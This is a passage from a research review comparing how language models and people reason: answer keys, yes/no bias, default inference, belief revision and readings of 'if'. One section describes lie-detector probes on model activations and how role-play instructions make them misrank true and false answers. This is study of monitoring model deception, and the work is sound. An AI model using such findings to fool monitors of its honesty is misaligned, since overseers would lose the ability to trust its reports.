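Arithmetic alone makes matched scores lower than ordinary ones. Someone with an independent 90 per cent chance of getting each version right will get all three right only 73 per cent of the time. A model's matched score should therefore never be compared with people's ordinary accuracy. Many experiments show each participant only one version so that nobody notices what has changed, which means they have no human matched score to compare with the model's.

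### Choosing the answer key

All these measures except the share judged true need an answer key. Suppose a researcher asks whether Carla has an overdue book when the list of people with overdue books includes only Anna and Ben. The answer is "unknown" under ordinary formal logic, but a librarian who knows that staff record every loan would say "no". If the researcher asks 100 members of the public, perhaps 80 say "no" and 20 say they can't tell. A model that answers "no" is wrong if the key is based on formal logic, but right if it is based on the librarian's answer or the public's majority answer.

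The answer key determines which human standard the model is compared with. Participants' answers show what people do, logic is one account of what they ought to do, and experts who follow a written procedure apply an institution's standard. If the key is the majority answer among participants, people as a group can never be wrong. A model that says "no" a hundred times also matches that majority perfectly, even though a fifth of people left the question open.

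*The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025) compares a system's ratings of news sites with those of lay participants and of NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites against set editorial standards. On 27 Italian news sites, the system, built on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, flagged every site that NewsGuard rated unreliable, but also many that NewsGuard rated reliable. The participants' ratings bore almost no relation to NewsGuard's, and of the sites they trusted, the system rated 77 per cent unreliable. Many of the system's verdicts therefore agreed with one set of ratings but not the other.

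A formal answer key can also count ordinary English as an error. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, tested 29 models on inferences with words such as "probably" and "might". If the premises imply that Savir will probably come to the party, the key's answer to "Is it not correct that Savir will probably come?" is "no". But people often ask such questions to invite agreement, and someone who replies "yes" may well mean that he will probably come. Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched the key 79 per cent of the time when the questions said "incorrect" or "invalid", and 18 per cent when they said "not correct" or "not valid". Hasan and colleagues recognise the ambiguity, but they collected no human answers, so their results can't show whether Sonnet's answers differed from people's or only from the key.

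### Differences that come from the test

If a study always asks "Is this statement true?", a judge who tends to say "yes" regardless of the statement will seem to have a truth bias. Hasan and colleagues check for this by measuring accuracy separately on questions whose answer is "yes" and questions whose answer is "no", then taking the lower figure. Always saying "yes" scores zero, and flipping a coin scores 50 per cent. Qwen3 0.6B, a very small model, was right on 55 per cent of all items but scored only 10 per cent on this measure, because it nearly always said "yes". Other models leaned towards "no", but less strongly.

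People tend to agree with survey statements regardless of their content, which is called acquiescence bias. Braun (2025) tested five models for it in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, mostly with questions about legal documents. In English, changing "Is this clause valid or void?" to "Is this clause valid?" made the models choose the negative answer 31 to 203 per cent more often. No clear pattern appeared in German or Polish.

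The models in Braun's study seem inclined to reject whatever claim a question contains, rather than to favour the word "no", as Braun concluded. Braun's conclusion relied on most models also seeming to say "no" more often when asked "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" A "no" to that question means that the clause is valid, but Braun compared it with the neutral answers that meant it was invalid. When the answers are matched by meaning, all five models said "no" less often than they chose the equivalent neutral answer. GPT-4o, for example, chose the first option (valid) 2,129 times in the neutral wording but said "no" to the "disagree" wording only 1,476 times. Neither tendency resembles human acquiescence.

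Asking each question in reverse can separate caution from a bias toward answering "no". Dong and colleagues asked models whether using a tool was wise, and also whether it was a mistake. They estimated how much evidence in favour of the tool a model needed before it was as likely to endorse it as not. A bias toward "no" raises this threshold in the ordinary wording and lowers it in the reversed one. If the thresholds are 4 and −2, for example, the real one is their average, 1, and the bias shifts each by 3. Of the 16 models they tested this way, four had seemed cautious mainly because of this bias, while the other twelve really were cautious.

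Forcing a choice between two answers removes the option of leaving a question open. Hasan and colleagues counted any reply other than "yes" or "no" as wrong. This made little difference for most models, but DeepSeek-R1 7B gave other replies 62 per cent of the time. Loru and colleagues asked models to classify news sites as reliable or unreliable, although the rating organisation Media Bias/Fact Check also has a middle grade. GPT-4o mini called 75 per cent of the middle-grade sites unreliable. The experts had not sorted those sites into reliable and unreliable, so the figure may show only where the model divides the two. Two-way answers can also hide differences in confidence. In 23 of the 36 main conditions in Laubrock's study, a model gave the same answer to more than 95 per cent of the texts, although the probabilities behind the answers varied between texts.

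Small changes in wording can affect results more than the thing under study does. When Laubrock swapped the order of the two options, the share of short chat messages that the model OLMo 2 attributed to an AI fell from 89 per cent to zero. Human experiments usually randomise the order of options for this reason, and experiments on models need to do the same.

World knowledge can also affect answers on a test of logic. From "All whales are fish" and "Moby is a whale", it follows that Moby is a fish. A person who rejects the conclusion may be reasoning badly, or may know that whales aren't fish. Replacing the familiar words with made-up ones ("All zorps are mivs, and Moby is a zorp") removes this influence. Hasan and colleagues similarly replaced people's names with the letters X and Y, and for 23 of the 29 models no group of names changed accuracy by more than 4.7 points. Replacing familiar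 words suits tests of strict logic better than tests of default inference. A reasoner who hears that Tweety is a zorp doesn't know what zorps normally do, so the experimenter has to state the default, and the test no longer shows whether the reasoner would have supplied it.

Automated scoring can itself introduce differences between models and people. Cacioli's program compared each answer with a list of accepted ones, and a human check found that it missed 30 per cent of the matches, often because the list was incomplete or the model had written too much. The second problem would affect people less if they typed one-word answers. Other studies use a language model as the judge. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) reprints the judge's instructions from *AbstentionBench*, where the judge receives the question, the model's reply and a label that shows whether the model should have abstained. With that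 label, the judge might classify a reply such as "probably 1912, but the records are unclear" as an abstention when the model should have abstained and as an answer when it shouldn't have. Researchers could test for this by hiding the label from the judge.

Fifty randomly chosen adults can support an estimate for the population they come from, but the 29 models that Hasan and colleagues tested are not a random sample of any population. Fifteen of them belong to Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen series, and models in a series share much of their design and training. The finding that nine of the 29 beat chance on the stricter measure therefore describes only those models and can't be used to estimate how often AI fails. Asking one model the same question a thousand times measures only how much that model varies. Laubrock treats each family of related models as a single case, which reduces 18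 comparisons to six cases but gives a more realistic margin of error.

### Looking inside the model

A model may answer wrongly even when it has the relevant information. To check, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that uses the numbers a network computes while processing text to predict something, such as whether a statement is true. Laubrock gave models negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Probes could tell the true statements from the false ones almost perfectly in every model, but several models that had only been pretrained answered poorly. Further training fixed their answers. From the answers alone, it would have seemed that these models had learned new facts.

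A probe can also find information that the model never uses. In Laubrock's authorship task, a program that only counted words did as well as the probes or better, so the probes' success is weak evidence about the models. In some models, probes trained on newspaper articles got the direction wrong on chat messages.

Role-play raises a further difficulty, because if a model playing a flat-earther says that the Earth is flat, it is unclear whether a probe for truth should classify the statement as true. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, define a model's "default belief" as what it consistently says as an ordinary assistant with no incentive to lie. (This is different from a default inference.) We treat actors in roughly the same way, judging their beliefs by what they say offstage. The researchers checked each default belief by sampling five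 answers. They then told three models to play 15 characters, including a medieval physician and a Party member from *1984*, and collected answers that contradicted the default belief.

Von Klinski and colleagues tested eight earlier probes by how often each ranked a true answer above a false one, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On Llama 3.3 70B, most scored between 0.86 and 0.94. But every true answer had followed ordinary instructions and every false one had followed instructions to play a character, so a probe could score well by detecting the role-play. When they put both kinds of answer after the character's instructions, a probe based on the follow-up question "Did you lie?" fell from 0.90 to 0.33, which means it usually ranked false answers above true ones.

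Part of the explanation is that probes don't reliably distinguish true answers from answers that follow instructions. In one test, researchers told the model to put its answer in square brackets and supplied a correct answer in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets. Nearly all the earlier probes scored the wrong answer higher. A new probe, trained partly on examples where the model was told to answer incorrectly, scored 0.98 on the harder role-play test and at least 0.90 on all three models. It may still have weaknesses that nobody has tested for, since on one model the "Did you lie?" probe passed every test for such confusions but failed the role-play test.

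Another limit on comparisons with people is that the study kept only questions the ordinary assistant answered correctly. The default belief and the truth therefore always coincided, so a probe that detects what is true would score exactly as well as one that detects what the model "believes". To tell them apart, researchers would need questions that the assistant consistently gets wrong.

### The same verdict for different reasons

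A model and a person may reach the same answer in different ways. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, argues this in Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, writing that "where a human judges, a model correlates." He describes an experiment in which 50 people and six models rated the credibility of news sources, and also describes the models as rating headlines. He says the models justified their verdicts with patterns of language, while people referred to facts and past events.

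The experiment he describes appears to be from a paper he wrote with Loru and others, but the paper differs from his summary. The experiment tested whole news sites, not single headlines, and the six models and the 50 people did different tasks. The models classified 2,286 English-language sites from their home pages, and the researchers compared the results with expert ratings. The people were compared only with the Gemini 2.0 Flash system, on the 27 Italian sites. That system rejected most of the sites people trusted, so they often disagreed. The agreement that needs explaining is therefore mostly between the models and the experts.

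The best evidence about the models' reasons comes from a test in which they saw only a site's web address. Gemini 1.5 Flash still reached an F1 score of 0.78 against the expert ratings, compared with 0.86 when it had the home page, so its verdicts must have relied heavily on what it had already learned about the sites. The models were also more likely to reject reliable right-leaning sites than other reliable sites, which fits with their associating certain political language with misinformation. But people use reputation too, and Quattrociocchi himself lists a source's track record among the things they consider.

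Loru and colleagues also asked the participants and the Gemini system to choose and rank five of six criteria. Both put factual accuracy first. The system ranked openness about ownership highly, while people rarely chose it and cared more about manipulative language and professional writing. The researchers suggest that people judge accuracy by understanding the content while models rely on associations between words, but the shared top choice isn't evidence of that. The system ranked its criteria before reading any of the pages, so its ranking is a stated policy, not a record of how it reached its verdicts. On ownership, the system's policy was closer than the participants' to that of professional fact-checkers.

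Quattrociocchi says that a model "cannot represent truth in the first place" and can't check its output against the world. But the news experiments didn't look inside any model, and Laubrock's probes recovered the truth of simple statements almost perfectly. This makes the first claim hard to defend, though it doesn't prove that a model has a concept of truth. The Gemini system also fetched web pages before giving a verdict, which is a limited way of checking.

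The narrower claim that matching verdicts can have different causes is sound and testable. Suppose a respected newspaper changes hands and starts inventing stories. A reader who relies on its name will keep trusting it, while one who checks the articles will not, even if the two had agreed about every newspaper until then. Researchers could show models and people pairs of newspapers that have the same name but different articles, or the reverse.

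## Do language models draw default conclusions and withdraw them as people do?

Psychologists tested people on default inference long before anyone tested language models. Their participants often departed from the formal rules, so a model that follows those rules perfectly may not reason as people do.

### How people draw and withdraw conclusions

In 1989 the psychologist Ruth Byrne published an experiment now known as the suppression task. One group of students read that if a woman has an essay to finish, she will study late in the library, and that she has an essay to finish. They then chose whether it necessarily followed that she will study late in the library, that she will not, or that she may or may not. *Cognitive Argumentation and the Suppression Task* (2020) reports that 96 per cent concluded that she will.

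Another group also read a third premise: if the library stays open, she will study late in the library. Only 38 per cent of this group concluded that she will study late. The first two premises support that conclusion, and the third doesn't imply that the library is closed. But readers know that nobody can study in a closed library, so they assume she needs both an essay and an open library. The premises don't establish that the library is open, so readers answer "she may or may not".

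For the remaining group, the third premise was that if she has some textbooks to read, she will study late in the library. Textbooks give her another reason to go but don't affect whether she can get in. The essay is still reason enough to go, and nearly everyone still drew the conclusion.

In textbook logic, an extra premise never removes a conclusion, so the students who answered "may or may not" were wrong, especially as Byrne had asked what *necessarily* followed. But according to *Human Conditional Reasoning in Answer Set Programming* (2023), an extra premise that gave an alternative reason, such as the textbooks, made students less likely to commit fallacies like concluding from her late night in the library that she must have an essay. Each student saw only one set of premises, so the experiment shows that groups with different information reach different conclusions, but not that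 anyone changed their mind.

Starting in 1993, Renée Elio and Francis Jeffry Pelletier gave people the benchmark problems that AI researchers had written to test default logics. In one problem, heavy blocks are normally on the table and normally red. Blocks A and B are heavy, but A is not on the table and B is not red. The formal rules treat the two defaults separately, so they allow the conclusions that A is red and B is on the table. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Kirkpatrick and Sterken, 2025) summarises the human results as showing that people often resist a default conclusion about something they know is an exception to another default.

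This caution may be sensible, because something that is an exception in one way is often an exception in others. A kiwi can't fly, and it also has hair-like feathers and no visible tail. Learning that a bird can't fly is therefore some reason to doubt that it is typical in other ways. The formal rules don't include this inference unless somebody adds it.

### Drawing conclusions from generics

Kirkpatrick and Sterken tested 28 models from 2023 and 2024 on 20 patterns of default inference, with 20 examples of each. A typical question was whether one can "defeasibly infer" that David has a tail from "Dogs have a tail" and "David is a dog". They also wrote matching questions about invented kinds, such as zarpies. The models' answers to the ordinary and invented versions correlated at 0.95 on average, which suggests that the models were responding to the form of the argument rather than to what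 they knew about kinds such as dogs.

The main scores cover 15 patterns that Kirkpatrick and Sterken considered uncontroversial, including Tweety and the Nixon diamond. Without worked examples in the prompt, Claude 3 Opus scored 96.5 per cent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 96.0 and GPT-4 93.5. Seven models scored close to 50 per cent and three scored far below that, with Code Llama 34B lowest at 6.5.

A model that always said "yes" would score about 80 per cent, because "yes" is the right answer for 12 of the 15 patterns. Kirkpatrick and Sterken treat 50 per cent as the score for guessing. Phi-2 and Llama 2 Chat 13B both scored almost exactly 80 per cent, so they may have done little more than say "yes" every time. The best models did more than that. Even if all of Claude 3 Opus's mistakes were on questions whose answer was "no", it still got at least 82 per cent of those questions right.

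The answer key came from experts' published judgements, and the study had no human participants. In one of the 15 patterns, dogs are hairy and have four legs, and Fido is a three-legged dog. According to the key, one can infer that Fido is hairy. Elio and Pelletier's participants often resisted this kind of conclusion, so a model that answered as they did would lose marks. A high score therefore shows that a model agrees with logicians, which on this pattern may mean disagreeing with ordinary people.

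Kirkpatrick and Sterken also told the models to explain their reasoning step by step before answering. The 18 models that had scored above 75 per cent lost 11 points on average. More than half of the total loss came from three older models, Yi Chat 34B and two sizes of Llama 2, which lost between 33 and 42 points each. The other 15 lost fewer than 6 points on average, and four of them improved, including one version of GPT-4o that gained 17.

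To find out what had gone wrong, the researchers read incorrect responses from three of the models and identified four kinds of error:

- Treating a generic as a universal. GPT-4 read "Snerfs are happy" as covering every snerf without exception. Its final answer, that one can't infer that snerfs who are also quandles are happy, was nevertheless correct.
- Confusing default inference with deduction. Gemini 1.5 Flash reasoned that Henry the hummingbird probably drinks nectar, but answered "no" because the inference was defeasible, "meaning it could be false".
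- Relying too heavily on frequencies. The published example, in which Gemini declines to infer that brave spiders spin webs, doesn't actually mention frequencies.
- Reaching a conclusion that doesn't fit the steps. Gemini remarked that even an unhappy hummingbird can drink nectar, then rejected the inference that happy ones do.

In both hummingbird examples, Gemini correctly labelled the inference as defeasible but rejected it for that reason, although the question was whether one could infer the conclusion defeasibly. It seems to have misinterpreted the technical term, and this may also explain some of the other lost points. The wording of the question did affect results. For one basic pattern, models' results with "reasonably infer" had a correlation of only 0.47 with their results with "defeasibly infer".

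### Default or deduction?

Kirkpatrick and Sterken's most critical finding is that most models either fail to distinguish default inference from deduction or read generics as universals. They tested eight inference patterns, each with three versions of a question. In the first version, they asked whether one could "defeasibly infer" that Tweety flies from "Birds fly" and "Tweety is a bird". The right answer is "yes". In the second, they asked whether the conclusion would "deductively follow" from the same premises. The right answer is "no", because Tweety might be a penguin. In the third, they changed the first premise to "All birds fly", which makes the answer "yes" again.

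In seven of the eight patterns, models that scored higher on the first question tended to score lower on the second. The correlation was stronger than −0.6 in six of these seven. If some models understood the distinction better than others, those that did well on the first question should also have done well on the second.

Negative correlations can also come from a general tendency to answer "yes" or "no". Suppose three models answer "yes" to 90, 60 and 30 per cent of the "defeasibly infer" questions, where "yes" is right, and to 70, 40 and 10 per cent of the "deductively follow" questions, where "no" is right. Each model distinguishes the two kinds of question, because it answers "yes" less often to those about deduction. But the models score 90, 60 and 30 on the first set and 30, 60 and 90 on the second, which is a perfect negative correlation. The one pattern with a positive correlation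 (0.90) fits this explanation. Its premises include "Tweety does not fly", so the right answer to both questions is "no", and a model that tends to answer "no" does well on both.

The average answers are better evidence. This table converts the scores for four of the patterns into the share of "yes" answers across all 28 models, with birds standing in for the various examples:

| Premises and conclusion | "Defeasibly infer" from "Birds fly" | "Deductively follow" from "Birds fly" | "Deductively follow" from "All birds fly" |
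|---|---|---|---|
| Tweety is a bird, so Tweety flies | 81% | 75% | 75% |
| Tweety is a bird and a sparrow, so Tweety flies | 76% | 69% | 68% |
| Tweety and Polly are birds and Polly does not fly, so Tweety flies | 59% | 39% | 30% |
| Tweety is a bird and does not fly, so Tweety flies | 13% | 10% | 7% |

In the first two rows, the models answered "yes" almost as often when the question was about deduction, and changing "birds" to "all birds" made almost no difference. These results support Kirkpatrick and Sterken, at least for simple cases and for the models as a group. In the third row, where the premises mention an exception, "yes" answers fell by 20 points when the question was about deduction, so some of the models must have treated that question differently. The last row shows that the models didn't answer "yes" to everything.

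The last column is less useful for the lower two rows. If all birds fly and Polly is a bird that doesn't, the premises contradict each other. In textbook logic, any conclusion follows from a contradiction, so the answer key has "yes", and models were marked wrong for answering "no", which most people would find sensible.

### Keeping the generalisation

A person can withdraw a default conclusion and still keep the generalisation behind it, as the librarian did with the book that went for repair. Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2024), in *Are LLMs classical or nonmonotonic reasoners?*, tested whether language models do the same. They asked seven mid-sized open models whether a generic such as "Birds fly" was true. If a model answered "yes", they told it that penguins don't fly and repeated the question. They used about 650 everyday generics and 260 abstract pairs such as "Birds have property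 P" and "Eagles do not have property P".

All seven models agreed with the generics significantly less often after seeing an exception. On the abstract pairs, four of them never agreed after the exception. Leidinger and colleagues say this is in line with human non-monotonic reasoning. But they also write that people still believe that birds fly after hearing about penguins, while a classical reasoner, who follows textbook logic, would stop believing it. By that standard, the models behaved like classical reasoners. The abstract pairs are a harsh test, though, because nobody knows in advance that birds have property P, so a single counterexample is a fair reason to doubt it.

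The other conditions make even the classical reading doubtful. Supporting examples also reduced agreement, to below 10 per cent for Mixtral on the abstract pairs, although hearing that owls fly is no reason to doubt that birds do. Unrelated facts, such as a use for garden hoes, reduced agreement to below 20 per cent for five of the seven models. The models may have treated the repeated question as a sign that their first answer was wrong. Repeating the question without an example would show how much of the drop comes from the repetition.

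More recent models are less likely to change their answers wrongly, at least when the new information is irrelevant. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tested models on hierarchies of invented categories and added facts about branches irrelevant to the question. Llama 3.1 8B, from 2024, wrongly changed its answer after more than a third of these additions. GPT-5.1 and Gemma 4 31B did so less than 1 per cent of the time.

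### Exceptions that the reader has to work out

Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2024), in *Belief Revision*, turned Byrne's experiment into Belief-R, a test for language models. GPT-4 wrote the premises, using a collection of everyday knowledge about causes and effects. Each item starts with two premises that support a conclusion, then adds either a further requirement, like the open library, or an alternative reason, like the textbooks. Five people answered each item, and the researchers kept the items on which at least four agreed, about 65 per cent of the total. This makes the answer key more reliable but also makes people look more unanimous than they are.

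The final set has 1,074 questions on which a model should withdraw its conclusion and 670 on which it should keep it. The main score is the average of a model's accuracies on the two kinds, so a model that always keeps its conclusion or always withdraws it scores 50. None of the about 30 models tested scored much above 50, although the larger ones were good at drawing the original conclusions. Models that correctly withdrew more conclusions also tended to withdraw more wrongly, and step-by-step prompting hardly helped.

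Two years later, the results were almost the same. *ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven newer open models on a sample of Belief-R, one of them in two settings, and every score fell between 48.2 and 50.6. Qwen3.5-4B, tested on the whole set, kept 97.3 per cent of the conclusions it should have kept but withdrew only 2.4 per cent of those it should have withdrawn. In Byrne's experiment, by contrast, most of the students who read the premise about the library staying open did not draw the conclusion.

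The same small model does well when the exceptions are explicit, so it doesn't seem generally unable to change course. It scored 94 per cent on LogicNMR, which states default rules and then updates the facts, and 93 per cent on BoardgameQA, where rules conflict and the text specifies which has priority. In Belief-R, nothing contradicts the conclusion outright, so the model has to notice that the new condition is necessary even though the sentence presents it only as sufficient.

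The wording of the question may also matter. Belief-R copies Byrne in asking what "necessarily" had to follow. Under textbook logic, the conclusion still follows after the third premise, so a model that takes "necessarily" literally will always keep it. Byrne's students read the word more loosely. Asking what the model expects to happen might show whether it missed the requirement or just took "necessarily" literally, because only a model that missed the requirement would still expect her to study late.

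### Exceptions stated as rules

Researchers have also tested models on explicit default rules, for which a program can calculate the right answer. In *Benchmarking Defeasible Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Tachmazidis, Batsakis and Antoniou (2024) translated rules from an older test for logic programs into English sentences about an imaginary species, the Arkons. GPT-4o correctly followed chains of eight rules such as "if A2 is an Arkon, then typically A1 is an Arkon", even when the rules were in random order.

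GPT-4o had trouble when one conflict between defaults depended on the outcome of another. Suppose that A1 is typically an Arkon unless A2 is one, and that nothing suggests A2 is. Then A1 is an Arkon. Suppose also that A0 is typically an Arkon, but that if A1 is one, A0 typically isn't. These two defaults about A0 conflict and neither has priority, so the right response is to conclude nothing about A0. GPT-4o made errors in all four versions of a longer problem of this kind. There was only one conversation for each version, so the results show where the model has difficulty but not how often it fails.

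Deveci and colleagues built a much larger test, in which models have to work out which arguments hold up against counterarguments. If one witness reports seeing Anna return the book, a second witness's report that the first was away that day defeats the conclusion that Anna returned it. A staff rota showing that the first witness was at work then restores that conclusion. The test has 1,440 formal problems, some with long chains of such attacks and defences. In six of the twelve tasks, the model has to add something that changes the outcome, such as a new counterargument.

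Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 82.4 per cent of the problems completely, while the smallest models solved almost none. Models often got most of a problem right without solving all of it. When classifying lists of claims, Qwen3.5-27B earned 89 per cent of the available credit but got every claim right only 36 per cent of the time. The study didn't include Claude or OpenAI's commercial models.

Reasoning before answering mostly helped here, unlike in Kirkpatrick and Sterken's study. Gemini 3.8 Flash's score rose from 61.5 to 82.4 per cent between its lowest and highest reasoning settings, and Gemma 4 31B's rose from 14.4 to 27.3 per cent when the researchers switched reasoning on. These models were specially trained to reason, whereas most of those in the earlier study were only told to think step by step. The tasks also differ, since a formal problem has rules to work through and doesn't depend on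 how people interpret a sentence like "birds fly".

More capable models can also write rules that identify the exceptions to a default. In *ABD* (2026), eleven leading models saw several small invented worlds in which a default sometimes fails, and had to write one rule that picks out the exceptions in all of them. A solver checked each rule. The stronger models soon produced valid rules so reliably that validity alone no longer distinguished them from one another.

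Practice with formal rules doesn't seem to help with unstated exceptions. Deveci and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B by rewarding it for correct solutions, and its score on new formal problems rose from 20.4 to 53.3 per cent. But it still withdrew its conclusion on only 1.6 per cent of the Belief-R questions where it should have.

### Changing an answer during a conversation

Sadhu and colleagues found that many models don't withdraw a conclusion they have already given, even when the exception is explicit. Their program generates conversations that introduce facts one at a time. For example, a model is told that zorps normally hum and that Deraw is a zorp, so it should say that Deraw hums. It is then told that Deraw is an exception and has to answer again. After each new fact about a default, the researchers also asked whether it had strengthened the conclusion, weakened it or made no difference.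 They tested nine models in 900 such conversations.

On default rules, GPT-5.1 was right about 97 per cent of the time when a new fact supported a conclusion it had just accepted, but only 3.5 per cent of the time when the new fact defeated it. The gap between these two conditions was 67 points for GPT-5-mini and 9 for Gemma 4 31B. The 3.5 per cent probably exaggerates how rarely GPT-5.1 revises its answers, because it changed its answer at some point in most conversations where the correct answer changed, keeping its first answer in 43 per cent of them. It may sometimes have switched to "unknown" when the correct answer was "no".

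Some models labelled a fact as weakening their conclusion but did not change the conclusion. GPT-5-mini correctly labelled 95 per cent of the defeating facts as weakening, but gave the right new answer only 20 per cent of the time.

Qwen3-32B gives the clearest comparison because it can run with or without extended reasoning. Its gap between supporting and defeating facts was 67 points without reasoning and less than 1 point with it. But reasoning does not always close the gap, since GPT-5-mini is also a reasoning model. The order of the questions also mattered. One Gemma model showed no gap when it answered first, but a 26-point gap when it first had to say what effect the new fact had.

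Sadhu and colleagues call this pattern confirmation bias, after the human tendency to accept evidence that fits one's beliefs and resist evidence that doesn't. But they didn't give the conversations to people, and Byrne's students can't serve as the comparison because none of them had to take back an answer. A fair comparison would give people the same conversations, with the same invented words, and count how often they say that a fact weakens their conclusion and then repeat the conclusion.

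## Do language models read everyday statements as people do or as textbook logic does?

People also draw default conclusions from how a speaker phrases something. When a neighbour tells a teenager, "If you mow the lawn, I'll give you 50 dollars", the teenager concludes that they won't get the money unless they mow it. This is a default inference because the neighbour can cancel it by adding, "You'll also get 50 dollars if you wash the car." Linguists call a conclusion that is suggested but not stated an "implicature", and they call this one "conditional perfection" because the listener strengthens "if" to "if and only if".

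Listeners take "If you're hungry, there's pizza in the oven" as a plain statement that there is pizza, and the if-clause only explains why the speaker mentions it. Linguists call such sentences biscuit conditionals, after an example about biscuits on a sideboard. Biezma and Goebel, in *The pragmatic ingredients to get perfect biscuits*, contrast that example with "If you are hungry, I'll give you some biscuits", where the offer does depend on the hunger.

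Textbook logic applies one rule to both kinds of sentence. It counts "if A, then B" as false when A is true and B is false, and as true in the other three cases. In this table, A is the mown lawn or the hunger, and B is the money or the pizza:

| A | B | Textbook "if A, then B" | "Only if" reading | Biscuit reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | True | True | True |
| True | False | False | False | False |
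| False | True | True | False | True |
| False | False | True | True | False |

The "only if" reading differs from textbook logic in the third row, where the teenager gets the money without mowing the lawn. The biscuit reading differs in the fourth row, where the guest isn't hungry and the oven is empty. Textbook logic counts the host's statement as true in that case, but most guests who found the oven empty would say it wasn't true.

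### Lawns and pizza

The readings differ only when A is false, so Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026) built their test around such cases in *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*. In one item, nobody has mowed the lawn, and Mary had said that Paul would get €50 if he mowed it. The question is "Based on what Mary says, is it true that Paul got 50€?", and the expected answer is "no". In another, John is not hungry, and Mary says that if he is, there is pizza in the oven. The question is whether there is pizza, and the expected answer is "yes". A strict textbook reader would give neither answer, because Mary's statements are true in both the third and fourth rows and so leave both questions open.

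The researchers gave these items to 313 native speakers of Catalan, English, Italian or Spanish, and to 25 models in all four languages. On control items, where A was true and the context settled the answer, models did about as well as people. On the critical items, people gave the expected answer about the money more than 88 per cent of the time, but the expected answer about the pizza only 57 per cent of the time. Most models did much worse, and the language made almost no difference. These are the published scores for three of them:

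| | Expected "no" (money) | Expected "yes" (pizza) |
|---|---|---|
| People | over 88% | 57% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11% | 3% |
| Falcon 7B | 6% | 47% |

Falcon tended to say "yes" to everything. According to Morosi and colleagues, eight models, including Llama, treated every "if" as "if and only if". Twelve models, including Gemini, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, followed the truth table and failed both kinds of critical item.

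The researchers coded people's answers as true, false or undetermined, but coded models' answers only as true or false and gave credit only for the expected answer. This makes it unclear what the twelve models answered, and some of their "failures" may be cases where they left a question open and most people did not. If Gemini had replied only "yes" or "no", its scores would mean that it usually thought Paul had got the money and the oven was empty, which no reading of "if" supports. More likely, it often replied that Mary's statement didn't settle the matter.

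The eight "if and only if" models may not have read "if" that way, because "no" is ambiguous. It can mean that Paul didn't get the money, or that Mary's words don't show that he did. A model that used "no" in the second sense would also answer "no" about the pizza, and would get the same scores as one that read "if" as "if and only if". The models answered in free text, so their explanations might show which sense they used.

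The type of model did not predict success. Reasoning models averaged 65 per cent and purely generative ones 64 per cent. The differences between open and closed models and between two kinds of network design were also not significant. But these averages include the control items, which made up two-thirds of the test. The classification also has at least one mistake, since it lists GPT-4o mini as a reasoning model.

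Seven of the eleven models that the study labels as reasoning models followed the truth table, and two used "if and only if". Two of the ten it labels as purely generative followed the truth table, and five used "if and only if". The type of model may therefore affect how its answers differ from people's, even if it doesn't affect the overall score, but these groups are small and the reasoning models were mostly newer.

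### When people hear "only if"

People don't always hear "if" as "only if". In an experiment in *Conditional inference and access to alternatives*, by Evcen, Bale and Barner, 98 people watched videos of a woman who pressed three buttons and heard an animal sound from each through headphones. She then said that if you press the blue button, it will play a dog barking. Participants answered "yes", "no" or "can't tell" when asked whether the orange button would play barking too.

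When someone had asked Mary which of the buttons barks, 65 per cent of answers were "no". When someone had asked her what the blue button does, only 22 per cent were "no", and nearly all the rest were "can't tell". In another experiment, people drew the "only if" conclusion less often when Mary had tried only two of the three buttons. Listeners therefore consider what the speaker was asked and how much the speaker knows. The lawn item includes neither, so its 88 per cent is not a general rate for how people interpret "if".

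When people take "if" to mean "only if", they seem to reach that reading before the literal one. Evcen and Barner report in *Already Perfect* that people reached the "only if" reading faster than the literal one, and reached it more often when they also had to remember a pattern of dots. This is surprising on the traditional account, in which listeners start from the literal meaning and infer anything further from it.

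### Ten patterns of inference

Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, tested a wider range of inferences. Their test has 20 items for each of ten patterns, 200 in all, and asks whether statement B "follows from" statement A. Models could answer "yes", "no" or "undetermined". Each pattern has two labels: "Everyday" for whether people would generally accept the inference, and "Formal" for whether it is valid in standard logic. The last two columns show how often the models' answers matched the Everyday label:

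| Pattern | Example | Everyday | Formal | Reasoning models | Ordinary models, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MP | It is raining, and if it rains the ground is wet, so the ground is wet | Yes | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| MT | The ground is not wet, and if it rains the ground is wet, so it is not raining | Yes | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| VT | 2 + 2 is not 5, so if 2 + 2 is 5, there is a blue car outside | No | Yes | 1.3% | 40.0% |
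| Ross | You must tell the truth, so you must tell the truth or lie | No | Yes | 12.5% | 50.0% |
| dFC | You may have cake or fruit, so you may have cake | Yes | No | 36.3% | 80.0% |
| eFC | It might be raining or snowing, so it might be raining | Yes | No | 58.8% | 96.7% |
| dSI | You may take the train, so you may also not take it | Yes | No | 16.3% | 38.3% |
| eSI | It might be raining, so it might not be raining | Yes | No | 2.5% | 41.7% |
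| CI | It is raining, so it is raining and cold | No | No | 100% | 88.3% |
| eDE | It must be raining or snowing, so it must be raining | No | No | 100% | 90.0% |

The cake example (dFC) is invalid in standard logic because "you may have cake or fruit" is true if only one of them is allowed, and that one might be the fruit. Standard logic accepts the conclusion in the Ross pattern, named after the philosopher Alf Ross, because anyone who tells the truth has done one of "tell the truth or lie". To most people, though, that conclusion sounds like permission to lie.

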